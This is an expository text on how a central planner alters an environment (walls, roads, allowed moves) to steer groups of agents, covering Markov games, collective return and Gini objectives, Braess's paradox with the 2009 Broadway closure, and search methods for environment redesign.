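# How a central planner can change an environment to steer a group of agents: allowed changes, ways of choosing among them, and the social objective

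## The parts of the problem: agents, planner, allowed changes and objective

Someone responsible for a group often cannot tell its members what to do, but can change their environment. A town can turn a crossing into a roundabout, and a warehouse operator can move the shelves that the robots drive between. The planner has to choose the right change, given how the group will respond. Suppose five players gather apples on a map divided by walls, each for its own benefit, and a planner may remove one stretch of wall. The best stretch to remove may depend on whether the planner wants the players to gather as many apples as possible in total or to end up with equal shares. *Should I tear down this wall?* (Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2020) presents a program, built at the AI company DeepMind, that chooses walls for either objective.

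Economists have long studied how changing payoffs shifts behaviour, especially in auctions, and people who model pedestrians or sheep have studied the effect of gates and barriers. Roboticists now also optimise the floor plan. *Differentiable Environment-Trajectory Co-Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) makes the layout a decision variable alongside the robots' paths, with intended uses in warehouses, factories and urban transport. Papers in this literature variously call the planner a central agent, principal, designer or interested party, but its situation is much the same in all of them.

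### The agents and their world

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a driver, a robot or a player in a game. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. After each step it receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the step went for it. In the apple game, an agent gets a reward of 1 for picking an apple. An agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one complete run.

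A *Markov game* places several such agents in one shared state. The state contains everything that affects what happens next, such as the positions of the players and walls and which apples are ripe. All agents act at once, and the next state and each agent's rewards depend only on the current state and those actions, possibly with some randomness. This is convenient for a planner, because a map with one wall removed is just another state, and the game continues from it under the same rules.

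Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, write such a game in symbols that come, with small changes of letter, to the following. There are k agents. At step t the state is sₜ, and the agents' joint action is uₜ = (u₁, …, uₖ). Then:

- next state: sₜ₊₁ ∼ P( · | sₜ, uₜ), where P is the transition function, a probability distribution over states
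- reward of agent i: rᵢ(sₜ, uₜ)
- policy of agent i: πᵢ(uᵢ | oᵢ), where oᵢ is the part of the state that agent i can see
- return of agent i over T steps: Rᵢ = Σₜ rᵢ(sₜ, uₜ), summed from t = 1 to T

Papers that train agents usually multiply each later reward by a power of a factor γ slightly below 1, so that early rewards count for more. The plain sum of rewards is enough for judging how an episode turned out.

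A group of capable agents can do badly when left to itself. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents on an apple game in which fruit grows back faster where more fruit remains, and never grows back in a patch picked bare. With two to four players, every training run ended with the orchard in good condition. With five to seven, the agents stripped it early in the episode and then had nothing to pick. A player who picks an apple gets all of it but shares the loss of future growth with everyone else, and the picker's share of that loss shrinks as the number of players grows. This is a *social dilemma*, in which what is best for each agent alone leaves the group worse off.

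Perolat and colleagues saw a similar collapse in their version. At the low point of training, their agents gathered less than half as many apples per episode as at the start, when they moved at random. The harvest recovered once the agents learned to knock one another out of play for 25 steps at a time, which kept the number of pickers down. Inequality was higher on maps where agents could shut one another out of part of the orchard, which is a first reason to think that walls matter.

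### The planner's choice

The planner does not play. It looks at the present state s and chooses from a *candidate set* A(s), which holds the interventions open to it in that situation. The set depends on s for mundane reasons: the planner cannot remove a wall that does not exist, or build one on top of a player. For each candidate a, a function s′ₐ gives the altered state s′ₐ(s), which is the same situation with that one change made. The agents carry on from there. At the end, an *objective* M turns their k returns into a single number, M(R₁, …, Rₖ), and the planner wants the candidate with the best expected value:

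a* = the a in A(s) that maximises E[ M(R₁, …, Rₖ) | play continues from s′ₐ(s) ]

If M measures something unwelcome, such as inequality, the planner minimises instead. The expectation E is needed because both the game and the agents' policies can involve chance, so removing the same wall from the same map may turn out well in one run and badly in the next.

The set A(s) includes a *null intervention*, a₀, which leaves the state unchanged, so that s′ₐ₀(s) = s. Without it, a planner whose only other options were five harmful walls would have to build one of them. The null intervention is also the baseline for measuring the effect of an intervention, which is the expected value of M with the change minus its expected value under a₀. A large M after an intervention is not evidence that the intervention helped if M would have been just as large without it.

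*A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) set out these parts before the apple games, for a planner facing a single decision-maker. The admissible set of changes contains a null element, a transition function maps an environment and a change to a modified environment, and a goal function scores the result. In one example, a website owner rearranges the modules of a page within a fixed template so that a visitor contributes more content. The goal function can also penalize the change itself, so a rearrangement with a small penalty can beat a slightly better one with a large penalty.

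Zhang and colleagues also address a difficulty that the formula above leaves out: an agent may find several decisions equally good. Suppose the modified page leaves the visitor indifferent between writing a review and reading one. The owner would like the visitor to write one but cannot count on it. The planner therefore judges each change by the worst of the decisions that the agent finds equally good, and chooses the change whose worst case is best. The problem is harder with several agents, since the same layout may have more than one *equilibrium*, a situation in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. A planner that removes a wall may know every possible equilibrium and still not know which one the agents will reach.

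The formula also assumes that the agents keep the same policies after the new wall is added. Agents that continue learning may behave differently from what the planner predicted. *Scaling Multi-Agent Environment Co-Design with Diffusion Models* (2025) starts from the observation that the best layout changes as the agents' policies change.

### Walls, payments and orders

A planner could also leave the map alone and change the agents' rewards. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) describes a planning agent that observes the players' actions and then gives them extra rewards or penalties. Player i receives rᵢ + rᵢᵖ, its original reward plus the planner's addition, while the transition function P stays the same. Removing a wall instead changes P, and so who can reach an apple, but the apple is still worth 1 to whoever picks it.

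Taxes count as payments. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), four simulated agents gather wood and stone and build houses for income. A planner sets the tax policy, weighing output against equality, but cannot see how skilled each agent is. In work by Willis and colleagues, the agents redistribute rewards among themselves, with each committing in advance to keep a fixed share of its rewards and divide the rest among the others.

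If nothing limits the size of payments, the planner can remove the conflict of interest between players by paying each one the sum of everyone else's rewards, as Baumann and colleagues point out. Each player's total is then the group's total. Payments can also be cheap. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who can only promise money, and cannot change the rules of a game, forbid any move or collect fines. In one example, two agents each choose between a fast service, worth 6 to a lone user, and a slow one, worth 4. If both choose the same service, its value to each of them halves. The outsider wants them to choose different services, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast service, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does better with the fast service whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does better with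 the slow one whatever agent 1 does. They therefore choose different services, and the outsider pays nothing.

That works because the split was already an equilibrium. In general, the cost of securing a particular outcome is the sum of the most each agent could gain by deviating from it alone. If the outsider wanted both agents on the slow service, perhaps to keep the fast one free for repairs, each agent would get 2 instead of the 6 it could get by switching alone, so the cost would be 4 per agent, or 8 in total.

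A new wall can steer agents that payments cannot, because it blocks them whether or not they respond to incentives or know there is a planner. Monderer and Tennenholtz state that their outsider must be able to see which actions the agents chose, and that the agents must believe it will pay. The agents must also respond to what the planner offers. A bonus does not affect a robot with a fixed controller that minimises travel time. Rewriting the reward function of a trained program does not change its behaviour if its policy no longer updates, because the reward function shaped that policy during training. Zhang and colleagues proposed their framework with such cases in mind, specifically people with settled preferences and robots with fixed hardware.

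One common method, attaching rewards to the states an agent can be in, also cannot produce some behaviours at all. Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010), in *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, left an agent's rewards alone and changed the dynamics of its world, meaning the probabilities that its moves succeed. Their clearest example is a two-by-two grid with the target in the lower-right cell. The planner wants an agent in the lower-left cell to go up and around the grid instead of stepping straight across. If the planner attaches rewards to cells, the rewards must rise along the desired route, or the agent will stop partway. But then the target is worth more than the upper-left cell, and the agent, which can step to either, goes straight across. Changing the dynamics instead produced the roundabout route.

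This argument covers only rewards attached to places. A planner able to fine a specific move from a specific cell could block the short way too. The grid therefore shows that physical changes and payments can achieve different things when each has realistic limits, but not that physical changes can do things no payment could. Payments for being somewhere are also much more common than payments for each separate step.

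The remaining alternative is for the planner to give orders. An order fixes an agent's action or replaces its policy, so the planner no longer has to predict what that agent will choose. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes an intermediate approach. It intervenes on one chosen agent, whose changed behaviour then alters the conditions the others face. The paper distinguishes this from methods that reconfigure the environment.

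These kinds of change overlap somewhat. One intervention that Kramár and colleagues tried is moving a player elsewhere, which is close to an order, although the player still decides what to do next. Walls can count as part of the state, as in that study, or as part of the transition function, which Rabinovich and colleagues alter. A planner may also combine several kinds of change. In *Position*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), the planner picks parameters that may affect both the transition function and the rewards, subject to a cap on how far it may move from the initial parameters. The paper's worked example uses only a tax on apples. The kinds of change differ in which symbol the planner can alter, which is s or P for a physical change, rᵢ for a payment, and uᵢ or πᵢ for an order.

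### Two measures of how the group did

The simplest objective is the *collective return*, the sum of what everybody got:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ

The usual measure of inequality is the *Gini index*, which the Italian statistician Corrado Gini devised for incomes in 1912. It takes the gap between every pair of agents and compares the gaps with the total:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2k · Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The double sum counts each pair twice. G is 0 when all returns are equal and 1 − 1/k when one agent has everything, which is close to 1 in a large group but 0.67 among three agents. Perolat and colleagues report 1 − G and call it equality.

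For example, a planner with three agents might have three options. It could do nothing, in which case each agent gathers 6 apples. It could open a wall, which lets the first two agents into an orchard that the third had to itself. Or it could move some apples closer to the first two.

| Intervention | Returns | Collective return | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | (6, 6, 6) | 18 | 0 |
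| Open a wall | (12, 8, 1) | 21 | 0.35 |
| Move apples | (7, 7, 5) | 19 | 0.07 |

For the open wall, the gaps between pairs are 4, 11 and 7, which add up to 22. Counting each pair twice gives 44, and 44 / (2 × 3 × 21) = 44/126, or about 0.35. For the moved apples, the gaps are 0, 2 and 2, which add up to 4. Counting each pair twice gives 8, and 8 / (2 × 3 × 19) = 8/114, or about 0.07.

With the same map, agents and forecasts, the planner's choice depends on its objective. A planner that maximises the collective return opens the wall, which gains the group three apples overall but loses the third agent five of its six. A planner that minimises the Gini index does nothing. A planner that seeks the highest total with a Gini index under 0.1 would move the apples.

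The collective return ignores how the apples are shared, so it would be just as high if one agent had all 21. The Gini index measures only how equal the shares are, and would be just as low if a blight left every agent with a single apple. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately track a group whose members have mixed motives. They report four measures, adding one for how late in the episode the rewards arrive and one for how seldom the agents knock each other out. But a planner that has to choose still needs a single ranking, which could also be based on other measures, such as the product of the returns or the return of the worst-off agent.

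The Gini index also has two technical problems. The first is that it has no upper limit when some returns are negative, which can happen in games where players can fine one another. Returns of (12, 8, −10), for example, give 88 / 60, or about 1.47. Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi, in *Inequality measures and the issue of negative income*, met the same problem in household data and proposed a different denominator, 2(k − 1)(T⁺ + T⁻), where T⁺ is the sum of the positive amounts and T⁻ is the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones. That version cannot exceed 1, and here it gives 0.73. Figures from the two versions are not comparable, since the open wall scores 0.52 on the new one and 0.35 on the original.

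The second trap is averaging each agent's return before computing the Gini index. Suppose a change gives 12 apples to one of two agents, chosen by a coin toss. Each agent can expect 6, so the Gini index of the expected returns is 0, but in every actual episode one agent gets everything and the index is 0.5. A planner that predicts each agent's average return and then computes the index will therefore rate this change as perfectly equal. Kramár and colleagues build their planner this way. They acknowledge in a footnote that it biases the estimate, but they don't pursue the issue. The collective return doesn't have this problem, because the expected sum equals the sum of the expectations.

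### Three questions for every case

In the table above, the planner's forecasts were given. Real planners have to obtain them, and the cases differ most in how they do so. Some have a reliable model of how the agents decide, while others run a simulator, try the change on the spot or learn from records of past behaviour. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the planner starts without knowing the agent's preferences. It makes a change, observes the response and rules out every set of preferences that does not fit.

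Three questions therefore apply to any planner that steers a group by altering its surroundings:

1. What may it change, and does the list include leaving things alone?
2. How does it predict what a change will do before making it?
3. What is it optimising, and which option would a different measure have picked?

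## Closing or opening a road when drivers choose their own routes

In a road network, the agents are drivers who each look for the fastest route to their destination, and the planner can open or close roads. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that a new road can slow every driver down, even if the road itself takes no time to drive, an effect called *Braess's paradox*. Closing such a road then shortens every driver's travel time.

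*Selfish routing* (Nowé, 2012) describes 4,000 drivers who travel from A to B every morning, through either C or D. The roads A–C and D–B each take x/100 minutes when x drivers use it, while A–D and C–B always take 45 minutes. If 3,000 drivers go through C, they need 30 + 45 = 75 minutes, while the 1,000 who go through D need 45 + 10 = 55. Drivers will then switch from C to D until 2,000 use each route and everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

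Now the planner opens a road from C to D that takes no time at all. The first driver to go A–C–D–B needs only 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 drivers take this route, the journey takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody gains by going back, because either old route now takes 85 minutes. With 4,000 drivers, a congestible link never takes more than 40 minutes and the alternative always takes 45, so the new route is the fastest whatever the other drivers do. Closing the road again saves each driver 15 minutes every morning, or 1,000 hours in total.

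The harm depends on the amount of traffic. With 2,000 drivers, the same road cuts the journey from 55 minutes to 40. It lengthens the journey only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. Above 9,000, the congestible links are so slow that nobody uses the connecting road.

Whether the road is open or closed, every driver's trip takes as long as every other driver's, so a planner that minimised only the Gini index would have no reason to close the road.

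### What drivers minimise, and the price of anarchy

Traffic researchers call the resting point in this example a *Wardrop equilibrium*. Every route in use between two places takes the same time, and no unused route is faster. Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, explains how to compute it. If fₑ drivers use link e, and the link then takes cₑ(fₑ) minutes, the equilibrium is the traffic pattern that minimises

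Φ = Σₑ ∫ cₑ(x) dx, with each integral running from 0 to fₑ

whereas the total time that all drivers spend on the road is

T = Σₑ fₑ · cₑ(fₑ)

In the example, a congestible link with f drivers adds f²/200 to Φ but f²/100 to T. A 45-minute link adds 45f to both. Φ therefore includes only half of the congestion and leaves out the delay that drivers cause one another, which they have no reason to consider. When the traffic splits evenly between the old routes, Φ is 220,000 and T is 260,000. When everyone takes the connecting road, Φ falls to 160,000 but T rises to 320,000.

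Minimising Φ is a convex problem, which computers solve quickly. If several traffic patterns minimise it, they all give the same travel times, so the planner can forecast those times reliably without guessing which equilibrium the drivers will reach.

The *price of anarchy* measures how much drivers lose by choosing their own routes. It is the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the lowest total that a dispatcher could achieve by assigning every driver a route. When a game's equilibria differ in quality, the definition uses the worst one, as in *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022). In the example, the dispatcher would keep the connecting road open and send 500 drivers along it. Those 500 would need 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would need 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. The price of anarchy is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Without a dispatcher this arrangement would not last, since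 any of the 3,500 could save time by joining the 500. Closing the road gives an average of 65 minutes, almost as good as the dispatcher's result, without anyone assigning routes.

When every delay has the form ax + b, where a and b are not negative, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any network. The example would reach that limit if the 45-minute links took 40 minutes, because closing the road would then cut the journey from 80 minutes to 60. Traffic models often use delays that grow with the fourth power of traffic, for which Roughgarden gives a limit of about 2.15. There is no limit if delays can rise arbitrarily steeply.

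A high price of anarchy does not mean that closing a road will help. The economist Arthur Pigou described a simple case in 1920. Two roads connect the same start and finish. One always takes an hour, and the other takes an hour if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. Everyone uses the second road and takes an hour, although an even split would cut the average to 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is 4/3, but everyone would still take an hour if either road were closed.

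### Choosing which roads to keep

A planner that may close any combination of roads chooses which links to keep. With m links there are up to 2ᵐ candidates, less those that cut the destination off, and the null intervention keeps them all. For each candidate, the planner computes the new equilibrium and the travel time it gives. The example has five links, and the planner can compare doing nothing with each single closure:

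| Link closed | Minutes per driver |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| C–D | 65 |
| A–D or C–B | 80 |
| A–C or D–B | 85 |

This approach quickly becomes impractical if the planner checks every combination. Fifty links give about 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take about 36 years to check at a million per second.

Roughgarden proved that if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm for choosing which roads to close can guarantee a result within any factor smaller than 4/3 of the best possible choice, even when delays have the form ax + b and all drivers share one origin and one destination. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the network, and P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution. The proof encodes one of these problems in a road network. In that problem, we are given two pairs of points and must find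 two routes, one connecting each pair, that never meet. A fast algorithm that guaranteed a factor below 4/3 could determine whether such routes exist.

Leaving every road open already guarantees a factor of 4/3, because the equilibrium in the full network is at most 4/3 times as slow as the dispatcher's best assignment, and no closure can beat that assignment. The guarantee is weaker for general delay functions, which need only be continuous and never fall as traffic grows. *Complexity and Approximation of the Continuous Network Design Problem* (Gairing, Harks and Klimm, 2013) reports Roughgarden's result that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below n/2, rounded down, in a network with n junctions. Leaving every road open guarantees that same factor. In a network of 100 junctions, the best guarantee a fast algorithm can give is therefore a journey at most 50 times as long as necessary.

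These theorems concern guarantees across all possible networks, including ones built to be difficult, so they do not show that leaving the roads alone is a good choice in a particular city. In the table above, doing nothing is within the 4/3 guarantee but makes each driver's trip 15 minutes longer than necessary, while trying the five closures one at a time finds the right answer. A planner can often improve a real network this way, but cannot be sure how much better the best combination of closures would have been.

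With one origin and one destination, closing k roads can reduce travel time by at most a factor of k + 1, so closing one road can at best halve it. This limit does not apply when two groups of drivers have different origins and destinations. Roughgarden describes networks in which adding one road increases travel times by an amount that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The difficulty also depends on what drivers care about. In a data network, the speed of a connection may depend only on its slowest link. *On the Hardness of Network Design for Bottleneck Routing Games* (Fotakis, Kaporis and colleagues, 2012) studies users who each minimise the delay on the worst link of their path, while the planner minimises the worst delay on any link in use. Such games can have both good and bad equilibria. Suppose one unit of traffic crosses the Braess network, and the delay on each link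 equals the traffic on it. It is an equilibrium for all users to take the connecting link and face a delay of 1, because a user who switches to an old route still uses one of the full links. An even split over the old routes would halve the delay, and removing the connecting link leaves that split as the only equilibrium.

Fotakis and colleagues judge each set of links by its worst equilibrium. They prove that, in a network with n junctions, finding a set within a factor of about n^0.121 of the best is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do this if P ≠ NP. This holds even with a single origin and destination and delays strictly proportional to traffic. The factor grows slowly but without limit, from about 2.3 for 1,000 junctions to 5.3 for a million.

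A planner's task is somewhat easier if it can adjust the size of roads instead of only keeping or closing them. Gairing and colleagues consider a planner that buys capacity for each road and minimises travel time plus construction cost. Finding the exact optimum is still NP-hard, but when delays grow linearly with the ratio of traffic to capacity, their fast algorithm comes within a factor of 49/41, or about 1.2, of the optimum. If all drivers have the same destination, a fast algorithm finds the exact optimum. The factors of 1.2 and 4/3 are not directly comparable, because only the first is for an objective that includes construction costs.

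### Networks that cannot show the paradox

The only networks whose shape makes them immune, whatever the delays and the amount of traffic, are the *series-parallel* networks. A network is series-parallel if repeatedly merging pairs of links reduces it to a single link from origin to destination. Two links can be merged if they join the same pair of junctions, or if one follows the other and no other link meets the junction between them.

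Without its connecting road, the example passes this test. A–C and C–B merge into one link, A–D and D–B merge into another, and these two parallel links then merge into one. With the connecting road, no links can be merged, because three links meet at C, three meet at D, and no two links run in parallel.

Milchtaich (2006) studied networks of two-way links in which every link lies on some route from origin to destination that visits no junction twice, and proved that only the series-parallel ones are immune to Braess's paradox. Later work extended this result to one-way links. Fotakis and colleagues show that series-parallel networks are also free of the paradox when users care only about the slowest link on their route.

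Networks that are not immune are called *vulnerable*. Some combination of delays and traffic would produce the paradox in them, but the actual delays and traffic may not. The network in the example with 2,000 drivers is vulnerable, yet its connecting road helps everyone. The test is therefore most useful when a network passes it, because the planner can then stop looking for closures that speed up traffic between those two points. Few large networks are likely to pass. *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (Fiorenza, Gorla and Salvo, 2026) cites earlier work finding that the probability of the paradox in random networks approaches one as the network grows.

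The October 2026 paper adds a way to repeat the check as roads close. This is difficult because of *redundant* links, which lie on no route that avoids visiting a junction twice. They don't affect vulnerability, but they make the simplification test unreliable, and in a network of one-way links, deciding whether a given link is redundant is NP-hard. The algorithm avoids having to decide this for every link by examining loops, starting with one nearest the origin. It runs seven quick tests on the loop. If any test succeeds, the network contains a copy of the Braess pattern and is vulnerable. If all seven fail, one particular link in the loop must be redundant, and the algorithm deletes it. The algorithm repeats this until it finds the pattern or no loops remain. If no loops remain, the simplification test determines whether the network is vulnerable.

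A redundant link stays redundant after other roads close, so the algorithm never has to examine it again. Checking after each of about m closures therefore takes total time proportional to m², or about m per closure. *An Incremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (Fiorenza and Gorla, 2026) achieves the same average time for roads that open. Both algorithms rely on the fact that closing a road can never make an immune network vulnerable, which also means that opening one can never make a vulnerable network immune. There is still no fast method for openings and closures in any order.

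### Broadway, 2009

Accounts of Braess's paradox often cite real road closures, including ones in Stuttgart, Seoul and New York. In one of the best-known cases, New York closed Broadway to cars at Times Square and Herald Square in May 2009. Broadway cuts diagonally across Manhattan's grid and creates awkward junctions where it meets the avenues. The New York City Department of Transportation's *Green Light for Midtown Evaluation Report* (2010) compares traffic before and after the closure.

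Its main evidence comes from GPS records of about two million taxi trips in September and October of 2008 and 2009. The department used East Midtown, away from the closure, as a control, mainly because the recession had thinned traffic everywhere. Average speeds changed as follows:

| Direction of trip | West Midtown (closure) | East Midtown (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound | +17% | +8% |
| Southbound | −2% | +3% |
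| Eastbound | +5% | +2% |
| Westbound | +9% | +7% |
| All trips | +7% | +5% |

Overall, taxis near the closure gained about two percentage points more than taxis elsewhere. This difference is small, and the pattern behind it does not look much like Braess's paradox. Broadway carried southbound traffic through Times Square, and southbound trips got slower. The large gain was northbound, and the department attributes it to better traffic flow on 6th Avenue. Removing Broadway from the junction at Herald Square allowed 66% more green time for 6th Avenue.

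In Braess's model, the remaining roads keep the same delay functions, and travel times fall only because drivers choose different routes. On Broadway, the closure made another road faster to drive at any given level of traffic. The city made dozens of other changes at the same time to signal timings, parking rules and street layouts. For example, it reconnected 7th Avenue across 45th Street, which spared southbound drivers a detour.

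The amount of traffic did not stay fixed either. About 1,400 vehicles an hour had used Broadway at Times Square, and the department says they moved to other routes, other times of day or other means of transport. Traffic on 7th Avenue at 44th Street rose by 53%, but total southbound traffic on the avenues counted there fell by 7.6%. Only 220 of the 1,400 vehicles were making through trips, so a model with one origin and one destination describes few of these drivers.

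A second set of measurements partly conflicts with the taxi data. Consultants for the department drove 5,723 timed runs along fixed streets in March and in the autumn of 2009. After adjustments for the season and the recession, both sources show that northbound traffic got faster. But southbound speeds fell by 6% in the taxi data and rose by 2% in the timed runs, while crosstown speeds rose by 3 to 4% in the taxi data and fell by 11% in the timed runs. The department trusted the taxi data more because they covered far more trips, on routes that people actually chose. The timed runs also concentrated on the cross streets where the department's traffic model had predicted the largest effects. Streetsblog NYC (2010) reported that Mayor Michael Bloomberg also had much more confidence in the taxi data. These arguments are reasonable, but they come from the people responsible for the project. The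 department also acknowledges that most of the changes were smaller than ordinary day-to-day variation.

The Broadway figures are good evidence that a city can close part of a major road without bringing traffic to a halt. They are at most compatible with Braess's paradox. Demonstrating the paradox would require showing that trips got faster because drivers chose different routes, while demand and the other roads stayed the same.

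The city had reasons for the closure besides speed. Injuries to motorists and passengers in the project area fell by 63%, and injuries to pedestrians fell by 35%. Pedestrians also outnumbered vehicles ten to one in the two squares. A planner whose objective included safety and pedestrians could have kept Broadway closed even if cars had slowed a little.

### Leaving the road open and steering the drivers

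A planner might also get drivers to avoid the connecting road without closing it. Gemp and colleagues change the agents' incentives by letting each agent learn how much weight to give other agents' losses. On a traffic network with Braess's paradox, this improved the outcome for every agent. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) change only the information that drivers receive, leaving the roads and rewards as they are.

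Their drivers are *Q-learners*, simple programs that keep a score for each route and usually take the highest-scoring one. Before each trip, a central recommender sends every driver a signal, which can be a route or something arbitrary like a colour. Each driver keeps a separate row of scores for each signal, so one that prefers the upper route after "red" may prefer the connecting road after "blue". The recommender's choice of signal therefore determines which row the driver uses and which route it will probably take. The trip then changes the score in that row only. The recommender selects signals that will strengthen a driver's preference for the old routes, or weaken its preference for the connecting road by having it try that road when the result will be disappointing.

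The experiments used 100 to 900 drivers, 3 to 93 different signals and 10,000 rounds of learning. The team scored the results from 0, when everyone takes the connecting road, to 1, when traffic splits evenly over the old routes. With 93 signals, the drivers scored very close to 1. With three, they did about as well as drivers who received no signals. Those drivers already did better than the equilibrium because their learning was imperfect. Random signals gave the worst results. A signal that never changes has no effect, since the driver uses the same row every time.

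The method's main weakness is its assumption that the recommender knows every driver's full table of scores, which Carissimo and colleagues call "God-like" and say will not hold in practice. The method also depends on drivers misjudging the connecting road, which is in fact the fastest choice for each of them. In the standard model with a very large number of drivers, recommendations cannot move fully rational drivers away from the equilibrium. A recommender that can mislead drivers for their common benefit could also mislead them for some other purpose.

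Closing the connecting link works even when drivers know every travel time exactly, and the planner doesn't need to know how they learn. But a permanent closure also applies on quiet mornings, when there are only 2,000 drivers and opening it would save each of them 15 minutes.

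## Stating which changes are allowed: modification lists, costs and restrictions

The possible changes to a road map are easy to list, because each link is either open or closed, but for a warehouse, a kitchen or a website, someone first has to decide what counts as a change. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to get from a starting state to a goal, have a standard way to specify this. They give an initial environment, a list of modifications, a cost for each, a budget, and a metric to optimise. The candidate set contains every combination of modifications within the budget, including the empty combination, which is the null intervention.

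Most of this research has only one acting agent, so its metrics usually describe how that agent behaves or how well it does, not the welfare of a group. The way of listing changes works as well for groups as for one agent, but some methods for searching the list do not.

### Budgets and thresholds

Zhang and colleagues work out one case in detail, in which an agent picks the cheapest way to complete a set of tasks and the planner can change what each task costs. If Δⱼ is the change to the cost of task j, and xⱼ is how much of that task the agent then does, the planner faces two limits:

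- for each task: Lⱼ ≤ Δⱼ ≤ Uⱼ
- in total: B₁ ≤ Σⱼ Δⱼxⱼ ≤ B₂

Setting Lⱼ and Uⱼ to 0 prevents the planner from changing task j. The total counts a change each time the agent performs the task, so a change of 2 to a task performed three times adds 6, while a change to a task the agent never performs adds nothing. A wall costs the same to build whether or not anyone walks up to it, so budgets for physical changes usually count the changes or add up their prices.

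A planner can also set a required result and look for the lowest-cost modifications that achieve it. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, describe a person who asks a greenhouse robot to water some plants and expects it to use a watering pail. The robot uses a hose instead, sprays the heat lamps and starts a fire. The planner could move the pail closer, remove the hose or cover the lamps. Goal state divergence is the number of facts that differ between the final state the person expects and the one the robot brings about. Since the planner may not know exactly what the person expects, it computes the smallest and largest possible divergence, then chooses the lowest-cost set of modifications that brings both below chosen thresholds. This method suits a planner that has to meet a safety requirement. If the planner has a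 fixed sum to spend, a budget is more suitable.

### Counting the candidates on a small grid

In 2014 Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced *goal recognition design*, in which the planner changes an environment so that an observer can tell early which goal an agent is pursuing. Their metric, *worst-case distinctiveness* (wcd), is the largest number of steps an agent can take without revealing its goal.

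*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) gives an example on a five-by-five grid. A robot starts in the middle of the bottom row and takes a shortest route to either the top left or the top right corner. It can climb the middle column for four steps before it has to turn, so the wcd is 4. If the planner removes only the move up from the starting cell, the robot has to go left or right at once and the wcd falls to 0.

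Blocking the cell above the start has the same effect. A planner that may block any cell except the start and the two goals has 22 cells to choose from. With a budget of one, it has 23 candidates, counting the null intervention. A budget of two adds 231 pairs, and a budget of three adds 1,540 triples. If the planner removes single moves instead, it has 80 to choose from, one in each direction between each pair of neighbouring cells.

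| Budget | Blocking cells | Removing any moves | Removing only moves on a shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 81 | 41 |
| 2 | 254 | 3,241 | 821 |
| 3 | 1,794 | 85,401 | 10,701 |

Some of these candidates are useless because they cut the robot off from a goal, for example by blocking both neighbours of a goal corner. Discarding them removes only 2 of the pairs and 47 of the triples of blocked cells, which hardly shortens the search. Ignoring moves that lie on no shortest route helps much more, because it halves the list of moves and so cuts the number of candidates by a factor of about eight when the budget is three.

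### General Environment Redesign

Pozanco and colleagues' method, *General Environment Redesign* or GER, searches such a candidate set as follows:

1. It computes a library of the plans the agent might follow to each possible goal. For an agent that plans perfectly, these are all the cheapest plans.
2. It lists the actions that it may remove. For some metrics, these are only the actions that appear in the library.
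3. It scores the unchanged environment and puts the empty set of removals in a queue.
4. It takes the set with the fewest removals from the queue and forms new sets by adding one more removal in every possible way.
5. It discards any set that makes a goal unreachable, scores the others and adds them to the queue. It keeps the best score found so far, and prefers fewer removals when scores are equal.
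6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until it runs out of time, memory or candidates.

This is a *breadth-first search*, because it tries all single removals before any pairs, and all pairs before any triples. The order depends only on the number of removals, so GER can use any metric it can compute for a finished environment. Earlier methods relied on shortcuts that work only for a particular metric, and typically stopped when they reached its best possible value, such as a wcd of 0. For many metrics nobody knows the best possible value in advance, so GER accepts any stopping rule. The metric still matters in step 2, because it determines whether GER can safely ignore actions outside the library.

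On the five-by-five grid, different metrics lead to very different changes. To keep the robot's goal private for as long as possible, GER removes four moves, which forces the robot up the middle column. Now suppose the robot is going to the top left corner, and the planner wants it to stay close to the top right one, perhaps because a second job may come up there. Removing two moves makes the robot go straight up and then left, which lowers its average distance from the top right corner from 5 to about 3.9. If the top right corner is dangerous, removing two other moves sends the robot along the bottom and up the left edge, which raises the average distance to about 6.1.

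Pozanco and colleagues tested GER on 300 problems from five planning domains, with a limit of 15 minutes each. For wcd, they compared it with the fastest method from the 2014 work on goal recognition design. These are the average times on problems that both methods improved:

| Domain | GER | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 1.0 s | 63.7 s |
| Depots | 1.0 s | 69.0 s |
| Grid | 8.1 s | 345.0 s |
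| Grid from a planning competition | 1.1 s | 119.9 s |

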